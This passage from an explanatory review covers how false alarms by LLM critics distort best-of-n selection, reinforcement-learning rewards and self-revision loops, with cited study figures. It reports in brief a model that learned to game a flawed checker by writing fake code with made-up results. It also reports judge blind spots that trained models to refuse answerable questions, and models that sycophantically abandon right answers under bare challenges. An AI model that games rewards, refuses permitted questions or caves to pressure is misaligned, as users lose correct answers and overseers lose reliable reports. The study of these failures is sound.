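Differences in rates between questions also distort forecasts. Iyengar used average acceptance rates to predict how much nine judge calls would improve on one for graduate-level science questions, and the predicted improvement was two to three times the real one. Using each question's own rates brought the prediction within 0.2 points of the real improvement. Before relying on extra samples, a developer can take problems with several known correct solutions and count how many have every correct solution rejected by the critic.

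### Ranking candidates by score

A critic can also score each candidate, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. If the critic is equally harsh on all candidates, such as by taking two points off every solution, their order stays the same and so does the selection. The one exception is a scale with a minimum score, where a very harsh critic may give several candidates a zero and the program must then choose among them at random.

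Thresholds are more sensitive than rankings to an overall shift in scores. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the large model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each solver so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about as many as expected by chance. The reward models had given higher scores to the large model's correct and wrong answers alike, which doesn't affect a ranking of one solver's candidates.

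A critic that is harsher on some proofs than others can change their ranking. Suppose a correct but terse proof deserves 7 points out of 7 and a flawed but carefully written one deserves 4. If the critic takes two points off both, the correct proof still ranks first. But if it takes four points off only the terse proof, for leaving out routine steps, the flawed proof wins 4 to 3.

The same can happen to a correct solution that starts from an unfamiliar but equivalent definition. Long solutions are at a disadvantage if the critic scores each one by its worst step, because every step is another chance of a false alarm.

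With this kind of harshness, more candidates can make the result worse. Suppose that 20 percent of a solver's proofs are correct but terse, and the critic gives them 5 points. Another 10 percent are flawed but polished and get 6, and the rest get less than 5. The program picks a correct proof only if the candidates include at least one correct proof and no polished flawed one. With n candidates, the probability of this is 0.9ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ, which is 20 percent for one candidate, 42 percent for four and 18 percent for sixteen. If the critic gave the correct proofs 7 points, the probability for sixteen would be 97 percent. Iyengar proves that, in general, the chance of success approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the highest scores as n grows.

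Ma and colleagues found some evidence that telling models to be strict makes them unevenly harsh. When told to follow the marking scheme literally, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gave more accurate scores, but all three models tested became worse at ranking the solutions to a problem. Rank agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) fell from 0.50 to 0.46 for o3, from 0.48 to 0.44 for o4-mini and from 0.53 to 0.48 for Gemini. Each problem had only three solutions, so these figures are rough. Still, a developer who ranks solutions would probably be better off without the strict instruction, even where it makes scores more accurate.

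### Ranking experiments

Ma and colleagues also tested selection directly. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464 proofs. Each selection method picked one proof per problem, and they measured the average expert score of its picks.

| Selection method | Average expert score, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Critic that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" | 2.48 |
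| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Best possible choice | 4.62 |

ProofGrader came close to the best possible choice even though it scored 12.2 percent of solutions in the main dataset more than a point too low. False alarms of that size evidently did little damage to the ranking, at least on these problems.

The yes-or-no critic can't distinguish between solutions that get the same verdict. If it rejects all 16, or accepts 5 of them, the program has to pick at random from that group. These ties probably don't account for the whole gap of 1.66 points, because ProofGrader also had reference solutions, marking schemes and repeated runs. Critics that scored from 0 to 7 without reference material did significantly worse than those with a marking scheme. Comparing the proofs in pairs took more computation than ProofGrader but didn't beat it.

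Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, ran a broader test called JETTS, which covers mathematics, programming and instruction following, with 10 judge models and 8 solvers. A solver gave ten answers to each question, including a default answer produced by always taking the most probable next word. A judge scored 0 if its choices were no better overall than the default answers, and 1 if it picked the best answer every time. The best judge averaged 0.18, and four of the ten scored below zero. On the two sets of mathematics problems with easily compared answers, no judge reliably beat taking the most common answer.

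When the judges in JETTS rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, they were so generous that several answers often shared the top rating, and the most lenient judges gave all ten answers equally high ratings. Results ranged from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on which of the tied answers the program happened to keep. This generosity was a bigger problem than excessive harshness. Comparing answers in pairs usually worked better, but ten answers require 45 comparisons instead of 10 ratings.

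In another JETTS procedure, a judge ranks unfinished solutions. The solver proposes ten next steps, and the program continues from the five that the judge ranks highest. A false alarm could be especially harmful here, since discarding a correct step also discards every solution that would have followed from it. The best judge scored 0.14, compared with 0.20 for a small reward model trained to score steps. These scores don't separate false alarms from other ranking mistakes, and newer critics might do better.

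Choosing the highest-scoring answer works better than keeping any answer a judge accepts on some tasks and worse on others. Iyengar compared the two methods on answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On competition mathematics, the answer with the highest combined score from a set of judges and reward models was correct 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for an answer that a judge accepted. On graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent for an answer that a single judge accepted. On these questions, the highest-scoring answers were apparently less reliable than accepted answers in general, which a developer would only discover by testing both methods on labeled examples.

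### Rewarding a model for what the critic accepts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the solutions with higher rewards more likely in future. A critic can supply the reward, such as 1 for a solution that it accepts and 0 for one that it rejects. A common method called GRPO compares the solutions within each group. If solution i receives reward rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the solution's "advantage" is

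Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that two of four solutions are correct and the critic wrongly rejects one of them. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The accepted solution gets an advantage of about 1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. Training therefore penalizes the rejected correct solution as much as each flawed one. If the critic rejects both correct solutions, all rewards are equal, so all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

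If false alarms are random, training should still move in the right direction as long as the critic accepts correct solutions more often than flawed ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They based the rewards on an exact checker and deliberately added errors to its verdicts. Randomly rejecting correct answers slowed training, but the models ended up performing about as well.

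Rejecting correct answers by a fixed rule had much the same effect. In one experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer that contained a common marker for displayed formulas. The models stopped using the marker, then received accurate rewards and caught up. By contrast, accepting wrong answers by a fixed rule did lasting damage in several experiments. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write fake code with made-up results, and its accuracy collapsed.

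These results seem to make false alarms a minor problem, slowing training without hurting final performance. *TinyV* (2025) treats the slowdown as more serious, describing false alarms by rule-based answer checkers as pervasive in this kind of training and severely damaging to its efficiency. The models in the arithmetic experiment could also avoid false alarms easily, by writing the same answer without the marker. Similarly, a critic that demands routine justifications might teach a solver to write longer proofs, which would only be a nuisance. It could do more harm if it rejected every available way of solving a certain kind of problem.

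### When a judge rejects a whole kind of question

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied such a case with short factual questions, using verdicts on whole answers rather than reasoning steps. In 814 training runs, they taught Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

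With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than not answering only if the judge accepts the answer more than half the time. This requires p·a + (1 − p)·m to be above 0.5, where p is the chance that the answer is right, a is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and m is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the judge makes no mistakes, the model should answer when it has more than a 50 percent chance of being right. If the judge rejects 38 percent of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the model needs a chance of about 81 percent. If this judge instead rejects nearly all right answers of some kind, the model should never give answers of that kind, however sure it is.

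The judges were language models that gave each answer a probability of being correct. At the usual threshold of 50 percent, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models being trained never learned to answer "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until each judge accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. One judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, despite giving it a 96 percent chance of being correct, because the threshold was above 98 percent.

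The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, and this judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Yue and Vance asked Llama for 187 other capitals of former states that it could name before training. It answered "I don't know" to 98 percent of these questions, but continued to name the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers prevented the model from producing the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94 percent of the questions it had refused.

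### Concentrated and random rejections

A strict judge makes a model more cautious in general, so Yue and Vance tested whether the pattern of the rejections also mattered. They trained models with an answer key and added random rejections until the models said "I don't know" as often as those trained with the judges. With random rejections, Llama refused to name 50 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 19 percent. Across the four judges, Llama refused 89 to 98 percent and Qwen 53 to 82 percent.

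They then copied one judge's verdicts on the training questions and changed only those on the 12 former-state answers. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that each model refused after training.

| Former-state training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

This is strong evidence that the false alarms caused the refusals, because everything else stayed the same. Four wrong verdicts among 750 training questions were enough to make Llama refuse most of these capitals. Even when two of the judges were less strict and accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 42 and 38 percent of the former-state capitals, compared with 4 to 5 percent when the same share of answers was rejected at random. With the other two judges at that setting, it refused only 3 and 7 percent.

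The models became stricter than their judges. Llama refused between 62 and 95 percent of the capitals of former states that its own judge would have accepted. A similar loss occurred with questions asking which country something is in, so the effect isn't limited to capitals. Combining the judges didn't help, because they tended to reject the same right answers, and a majority vote of five caused the same loss.

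The judges changed which questions the models refused but hardly changed how many. The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall rate of "I don't know". Out of 100 new questions, models trained with a judge refused 25.5 that they could have answered, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict random rejections.

Evenly spread false alarms caused a different kind of damage. On one dataset, the answer key listed only a few wordings of each answer and rejected 37 to 39 percent of right answers of all kinds. Llama learned to say "I don't know" to 70 percent of new questions and ended up slightly worse than before training. Four of six Qwen runs ended with the model saying "I don't know" to every question. In the arithmetic experiment, random rejections only caused a delay, but the models there had no reward for giving up.

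Wrongly accepted answers also had different effects in the two studies. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the model memorized a rewarded wrong answer for that question, and almost none of the effect carried over to new questions. In the arithmetic experiments, the wrongly accepted answers shared a feature that the model could reproduce on any question. The likely explanation is that a model generalizes from a critic's mistakes, whether false alarms or missed errors, when they follow a pattern it can recognize.

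If that is right, a step-by-step critic that regularly rejected a valid proof technique could teach a solver to avoid it. Nobody has shown this for step-level critics, and Yue and Vance did not test longer answers. Their advice for finding such gaps before training would be easy to apply to step-level critics, though. A developer can have the critic judge solutions known to be correct and count the rejections separately for each kind of problem or method.

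## What false alarms do to revision loops

In a revision loop, a false alarm does harm when it leads the solver to replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the solver keeps its right answer, the false alarm does no harm and may even lead the solver to explain a step more clearly.

### The break-even point

Take a single round, in which a solver answers, a critic comments, and the solver answers again. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, g the share of wrong answers that the round corrects, and l the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

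p + (1 − p)g − p·l.

This is higher than p only if (1 − p)g is larger than p·l, which means that

p < g / (g + l).

If a revision round corrects 30 percent of wrong answers and makes 10 percent of right answers wrong, it breaks even when the solver's initial accuracy is 75 percent. A solver that gets 600 of 1,000 problems right gains 120 correct answers and loses 60. At the same rates, a solver that gets 900 right gains 30 and loses 90.

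Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same condition as g > l·p/(1 − p). The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 at 75 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. At 95 percent, a round that spoils more than one in 19 right answers therefore lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong answer.

Some real models are already accurate enough that revision makes them worse. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their own answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0 percent of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy if a model starts above about 87 percent. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89 percent and lost 1.1 points. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones on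 the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, but it still gained 25.5 points because it had started at 17 percent.

Both g and l depend on the critic's error rates. If the solver changes only solutions that the critic rejects, then g = d·r and l = f·s, where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, r is the chance that a revision repairs a flawed solution after an alarm, and s is the chance that it spoils a correct one. If r and s are equal, the break-even accuracy is d/(d + f), and the round helps exactly when more than half of the alarms are correct. With GPT-5.5's rates on Kong and colleagues' proofs, the break-even accuracy would be 78 percent. A solver that more often keeps its correct solutions after false alarms has a lower s, so the same critic can help it even when the solver's accuracy is higher.

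### Repeated rounds

If g and l stay constant, accuracy after each round is g plus (1 − g − l) times the previous accuracy. It stops changing when it reaches the break-even point, g/(g + l). With the rates from the example, a solver that starts at 90 percent falls to 84 and then 80.4 percent, and one that starts at 60 percent rises to 66 and then 69.6 percent. Both approach 75 percent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They used the two rates introduced in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024): the chance of keeping a right answer (1 − l) and the chance of correcting a wrong one (g). They measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the observed accuracy. When they artificially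 changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

But their prompt only asked the question again and contained no critique. With a critic in the loop, g may fall from round to round as the easy errors disappear, and the critic may repeat the same false alarm until the solver changes the correct step. The formula also assumes that every answer goes through every round, which isn't true of a loop that stops when the critic accepts an answer.

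The two rates may also change as solvers improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. In its data, miscalculations, which are easy to fix on a second look, made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but 22 percent of DeepSeek's. If this holds generally, g falls as p rises, so the break-even point drops as the solver improves towards it. The evidence comes from only three models, so it is suggestive at best.

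### Early loops without outside help

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could improve their reasoning by criticizing themselves. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of the revision loops in this work had used the answer key to decide when to stop. The researchers ran such loops with and without the key. In each round, the model reviewed its answer and then answered again, given the review. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

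| Model and benchmark | First answer | With the answer key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

With the answer key, the loop never revises a right answer, so l is zero and accuracy can't fall. On a multiple-choice question, the key also rules out a wrong first choice, leaving the model fewer options to guess from. Without the key, every model lost accuracy on every benchmark, except that GPT-4's accuracy was unchanged after one round on a third benchmark.

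On GSM8K, GPT-4 had 8 fewer right answers out of 200 after the round of revision. Reitich points out that only nine answers were originally wrong, so the round must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. That is 4 to 9 percent of the originally right answers, a rate that would be tolerable for a weaker solver.

In a math problem from one published transcript, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and a pack of four costs $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When it reviewed this solution, it hallucinated an error. It again calculated that he spends $2.50 a day, but then multiplied this by the 15 packs he buys instead of the 30 days, which gave a final answer of $37.50.

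The model in this transcript was told to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues tried other wordings on two more models. After one round, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0 to 43.5 percent with a prompt that described the answer as possibly right or wrong, but only to 58.0 percent with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. The wording affected the size of the loss, but none of the three prompts raised accuracy.

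Stechly and colleagues ran longer loops, with up to 15 rounds, on problems that a program can check exactly. GPT-4 wrote each solution, and either GPT-4 or the program criticized it. In a third setup, GPT-4 received no criticism, only the original problem again until the program accepted an answer. Each figure below is the percentage of 100 problems solved.

| Task | First answer | GPT-4 as critic | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts |
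|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocksworld with obscure names | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

In graph coloring, GPT-4 rejected nearly all correct solutions, so the loop discarded them and ended with later, worse answers. Scores also fell on the Game of 24 and the obscured Blocksworld, but only by two and four problems, which could partly be chance. Self-criticism helped only in ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected just 15 percent of correct plans and the score rose by 15 points.

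Replacing GPT-4 with the checking program as the critic turned the losses into gains. Most of the benefit came from reliably accepting correct answers and guessing repeatedly, since fresh attempts did about as well as criticism on two tasks. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87 percent, so accurate criticism can help more than another guess.

### Giving up right answers when challenged

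Other early experiments tested whether a model would defend a right answer. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) took problems that ChatGPT had solved and had it debate a second copy given a wrong solution. They ran each debate twice, with a different side opening each time, and counted a failure if the two copies agreed on a wrong answer in either debate. ChatGPT failed on 41.6 percent of the GSM8K problems and on between 23 and 96 percent of those in each of the other benchmarks.

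In the FlipFlop experiment from *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), ten models answered classification questions and then received one of five short challenges that gave no argument and named no error. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so they could partly distinguish the two. GPT-4, for example, changed 30 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points, because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones and because changing a wrong answer doesn't always make it right. Training one small model on artificial conversations of this kind reduced its loss by about half or slightly more.

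### Newer models and checkable answers

These experiments used models that are now old, and later results are more favorable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested revision without outside feedback on logic problems, difficult reasoning questions and word games. They compared five sets of results, one of which combines two versions of Gemini Pro. When results were pooled across models, accuracy or game scores rose significantly on every benchmark. Results improved in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark.

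The share of right answers that survived varied widely, which the pooled gains don't show. The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, with g, l and the break-even accuracy calculated from the published shares of corrected and spoiled answers. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected (g) | Right answers spoiled (l) | Break-even accuracy |
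|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT problems | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% | 37% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 14% |

When Haiku revised its answers on BBEH multiple choice, it corrected 51 of the 260 wrong ones and spoiled 53 of the 140 right ones. It gained 12.75 percentage points of accuracy from the corrections and lost 13.25 from the new errors. If only the net drop of half a point were reported, readers would miss that revision changed whether the answer was right on about a quarter of the questions.

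Haiku's accuracy on HLE rose after the second pass even though it kept only 5 of its 22 right answers, because it started with 178 wrong answers and corrected 22 of them. A user who received one of the 17 answers that changed from right to wrong would have been better off without the second pass.

In a SAT problem, the solver has to set variables to true or false so that a formula holds. The formula is a set of clauses, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₅ is true", and every clause must contain at least one true statement. Finding an assignment that works can be very hard, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses. Haiku repaired 42 of its 57 wrong assignments and broke none of its 177 right ones.

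Checkable constraints help prevent false alarms because they restrict what can count as an objection. To reject an assignment, the critic has to name a clause that fails, which anyone can check by looking up three or so values. The critic doesn't have to decide whether an argument is rigorous enough. Correct alarms are also more useful, because the solver can see from the failed clause which variables to reconsider.

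Even when an answer can be checked, the model has to carry out the check accurately, and GPT-4 failed to do so with graph colorings. Stav and colleagues used newer models, and for SAT they prompted them to go through the clauses one by one, which probably helped.

Another weakness of the comparison between SAT and the other benchmarks is that the procedures differed. For SAT, the model criticized and revised its answer in one step, while for BBEH and HLE it wrote a separate critique first, which could explain some of the difference in spoiled answers. A comparison within BBEH partly avoids this problem. Stav and colleagues had two language models score its 23 tasks by how easy their answers are to verify, and tasks with higher scores tended to gain more from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65). For instance, word sorting gained 7.9 points, while movie recommendation lost 4.3.

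Stronger models may also be better at keeping right answers. On BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro changed only 3.5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, about a tenth of Haiku's rate. But it started at 84 percent accuracy, close to its break-even accuracy of about 88 percent, and revision added only one point.

Zhang's results are less encouraging than those of Stav and colleagues. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. So we can't conclude that models have learned to correct themselves in general. Any claim that self-correction works or fails should include the task, the prompt and the starting accuracy.

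The gains should also be compared with what other methods achieve using the same amount of computation. When Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other's GSM8K solutions, accuracy rose from 76.7 to 83.0 percent with nine responses per problem. Taking the most common answer from nine independent responses gave 88.2 percent. Stav and colleagues made no such comparison, so some of their gains might be possible without any criticism.

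### Why a right answer turns wrong

A fall in accuracy after criticism may not be caused by false alarms. The solver may have accepted a hallucinated error, as in the yogurt problem. It may have changed its answer because it was challenged, without finding any error. Or it may have answered the question anew and by chance done worse the second time. These explanations call for different remedies and lead to different predictions.

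If a model asked to revise its answer just answers the question again, the revised answer should be right about as often as a fresh one. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* with 709 four-option mathematics questions. They showed each of five models its first answers and let it keep or change them. Over ten runs, the accuracy of four models was not significantly different from when they answered again from scratch, and the fifth did slightly worse. Human annotators improved from 83 to 88 percent under the same conditions, so a second look could have helped.

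Haiku's HLE results are similar. After revision, it was right on 23 percent of the questions it had first answered correctly and on 12 percent of the others. If keeping the first answer had been a real option during revision, the gap should have been much wider.

But answering anew can't explain everything. When Tao and colleagues had the models guess the star ratings of film reviews, all five models' revised guesses were significantly worse than their fresh ones. The ChatGPT debates provide stronger evidence, because Wang and colleagues also had ChatGPT solve each GSM8K problem nine more times. Even on problems it got right all nine times, ChatGPT gave up the right answer in the debates in 35.1 percent of cases. If it had merely solved these problems again, it would almost never have got them wrong.

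If models give up right answers out of deference, a challenge should make them do so even when it names no error, and more often when it sounds more confident. Laban and colleagues found both effects. The models they tested changed 21 percent of their right answers when asked whether they were absolutely certain, and 54 percent when the user added "I don't think so". Neither challenge contained any information about the question, so the difference must come from the wording.

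Zhang found the same effect while holding the first answers fixed. Eleven models received five different instructions to revise the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell with all five instructions, and fell least with the neutral one. When the instructions pressed harder for a change, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

ChatGPT's failures in the debates reflect both deference and confusion. Wang and colleagues read 30 of the failures on GSM8K. In half of them, ChatGPT apologized and immediately accepted the wrong solution. In another 30 percent it argued only about something unimportant, and in the remaining 20 percent it misunderstood its opponent. ChatGPT also failed on 37.4 percent of the problems where it had separately judged the opponent's solution to be wrong, so it often gave in to a solution it could recognize as wrong.

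Reitich isolated the effect of what the solver reads by holding the original solutions fixed and changing only the accompanying text. The experiment used 357 programs that Llama 3.2 had written and that passed their tests. When Llama revised them with only the task in view, it broke 28 of them, or 7.8 percent. When it also saw text that another model, Mistral, had written to help, it broke 100, or 28.0 percent. The programs, instructions and tests were the same, so Mistral's text must have caused the additional damage.

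Mistral's text wasn't a critique, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage a false alarm does. It does show that plausible but unhelpful text can lead a solver to break working code, and that solvers break some working code without such text. Attributing all 100 broken programs to Mistral's text would overstate its effect by more than a third.

Some false alarms arise in the solver's own reasoning, before any critic is involved. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) examines how often a reasoning model writes "Wait" after partial solutions with and without a planted error. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote it after 47.1 percent of the flawed partial solutions and 19.9 percent of the error-free ones. After training, those rates rose to 73.7 and 25.4 percent, which made the word a better signal of errors but also a more frequent false alarm. The model may write "Wait" without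 changing its answer, so these figures are at most an upper limit on the damage.

An evaluator also can't rely on asking another model why an answer changed. In the same paper, human experts labeled 60 sentences according to whether they contained a revision. By their labels, the rate of revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 percent during training. Two language models labeled the same sentences, and by one model's labels the rate fell from 26.0 to 12.9 percent.

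None of these experiments compares all three explanations on the same solutions. An experiment could do so by starting with solutions that experts have labeled error-free and giving the solver one of the following: the problem alone, the solution with a neutral request to review it, the solution with a bare challenge, or the solution with a specific false alarm. The error rate in the first condition would measure the effect of answering anew, and the increases in the others would show how much a review request, a challenge and an invented defect each add. The test should also include flawed solutions with correct alarms, because otherwise a solver that ignores all criticism would get a perfect score.

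### Designing a loop that can keep a right answer

The prompt should make "no change" an acceptable result. On the open-ended BBEH tasks, Stav and colleagues told the critic not to assume that the answer was wrong, to flag only specific errors, and otherwise to write "No errors found". Haiku still changed 24 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, so allowing "no change" isn't enough by itself.

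A developer can detect the most extreme cases by counting how often the solver changes its answer. In Codenames, a game in which players give one-word clues, Haiku replaced its clue in 99 percent of turns, and its score fell. A loop that never changes an answer is also useless. In one of Zhang's tests, the program kept the first answer unless the model's output clearly called for a change. OLMo-3-7B's output never did, so the loop made a second call for each question without correcting or spoiling any answers.

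A program can undo a bad revision if it keeps the original solution. It can save every version and have a judge compare them at the end, but their order may bias the judge. Reitich had a model choose among four answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems. When the original answer came first, the model chose it 79 percent of the time. When the order was shuffled, the model chose the original only 28 percent of the time, and the estimated share of right answers it abandoned rose from 1.7 to 8.4 percent. The share of wrong answers it corrected also rose, from 26 to 35 percent, so putting the original first helps preserve both right and wrong answers.

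The loop should also stop once the critic accepts a solution, because every further round risks another false alarm. Suppose a critic has a false-alarm rate of 20 percent and a detection rate of 70 percent, and each revision has a 50 percent chance of being right. If every solution goes through every round, accuracy falls from 80 percent to about 78 percent. If solutions instead leave the loop when the critic first accepts them, about 86 percent end up right. These figures assume that the critic's verdicts are independent from round to round, and a critic that always rejects the same correct solution would do more harm.

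Requiring several acceptances in a row guards against missed errors but also rejects more correct solutions. With the same rates and independent verdicts, a flawed solution would pass five checks in a row 0.2 percent of the time, but a correct one would pass only 33 percent of the time. The other two thirds of correct solutions would go back for revision, so a loop with this rule needs some way to dismiss false alarms.

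Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a loop of this kind for olympiad proofs. It works as follows:

1. The solver writes a proof, then reviews and improves it.
2. The critic checks every step and writes a "bug report" that separates critical errors from gaps in justification.
3. In an optional step, a model reviews the report and deletes any issue that isn't real.
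4. The solver revises the proof in response to the remaining issues, and the critic checks it again.
5. The program accepts the proof only if it passes five checks, and gives up if serious problems persist.

The critic's prompt has the same requirements as GIMO, the strict prompt that caused so many false alarms in Mahdavi and colleagues' tests. The review of the bug report is one defense against such false alarms. The solver is another, because it may reject an objection, keep its argument, and rewrite the passage to make it clearer.

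The pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the same models chose the best of 32 of their own solutions, they scored between 21 and 38 percent. Huang and Yang report that their critic seldom missed critical errors but sometimes demanded justification for nearly trivial statements. They did not count these mistakes or run the pipeline without the review step, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from removing false alarms.

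The break-even formula does show why such a review could be worthwhile. The critic in the example above has a g of 35 percent and an l of 10 percent, so its break-even accuracy is 78 percent. If a second check dismissed three quarters of the false alarms and a tenth of the correct alarms, g would fall to 31.5 percent and l to 2.5 percent, and the break-even accuracy would rise to 93 percent. Revising only on confirmed errors would help a solver that is right 85 or 90 percent of the time, while revising on every alarm would lower its accuracy.

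A developer should still measure g and l on labeled problems before turning the loop on, and compare the loop with always keeping the first answer and with always accepting the revision. Zhang tried a program that predicted from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the program raised accuracy from 80.8 to 86.0 percent, while revising every answer lowered it to 72.3 percent. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal reasoning, the program left accuracy at 56.1 percent, while revising every answer raised it to 83.7 percent.

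## Choosing how strict to make a critic

A developer can make a critic stricter or more lenient by rewording its prompt, steering its hidden states, or changing how many objections it takes to reject a solution. A stricter critic usually misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms, so the best setting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Weighing the two costs

As before, let e be the share of flawed solutions, f the false-alarm rate and d the detection rate. If a false alarm costs F and a missed error costs M, the average cost per solution is

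(1 − e)·f·F + e·(1 − d)·M.

Suppose a publisher uses gpt-oss-120B to check 1,000 proofs for a book of solutions. An editor spends 15 minutes dismissing each false alarm, which costs 20 dollars. An error that reaches print costs 200 dollars more than one the critic catches. The table compares the lenient OPC prompt with the strict GIMO prompt, using the error rates from Mahdavi and colleagues' tests. The first two rows use the mix of proofs from those tests, and the last two apply the same error rates to proofs from a better solver.

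| Flawed proofs | Prompt | False alarms | Missed errors | Total cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | OPC | 47 | 62 | about 13,300 |
| 78% | GIMO | 162 | 3 | about 3,800 |
| 10% | OPC | 194 | 8 | about 5,500 |
| 10% | GIMO | 664 | fewer than 1 | about 13,300 |

The strict prompt saves the publisher a lot of money with the weak solver and more than doubles the cost with the good one. In general, if a stricter setting raises the false-alarm rate by Δf and the detection rate by Δd, it pays for itself when

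M/F > ((1 − e)/e) · (Δf/Δd).

Here GIMO is justified for the weak solver only if a missed error is at least twice as harmful as a false alarm, and for the good solver only if it is about 62 times as harmful. A developer who can't say exactly how harmful each mistake is may still know whether the ratio is above or below such a threshold.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. In best-of-n selection, the system may only have to draw another sample, but in a revision loop the model can change a right answer to a wrong one.

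### When a person reads the alarms

A person who reads a false alarm loses time, and may also believe it and "correct" something that was right. McAleese, Pokorny and others at OpenAI studied this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. As McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe, they trained it in four steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were told to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
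2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one caught the bug, missed anything serious, contained a nitpick or invented a problem.
3. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

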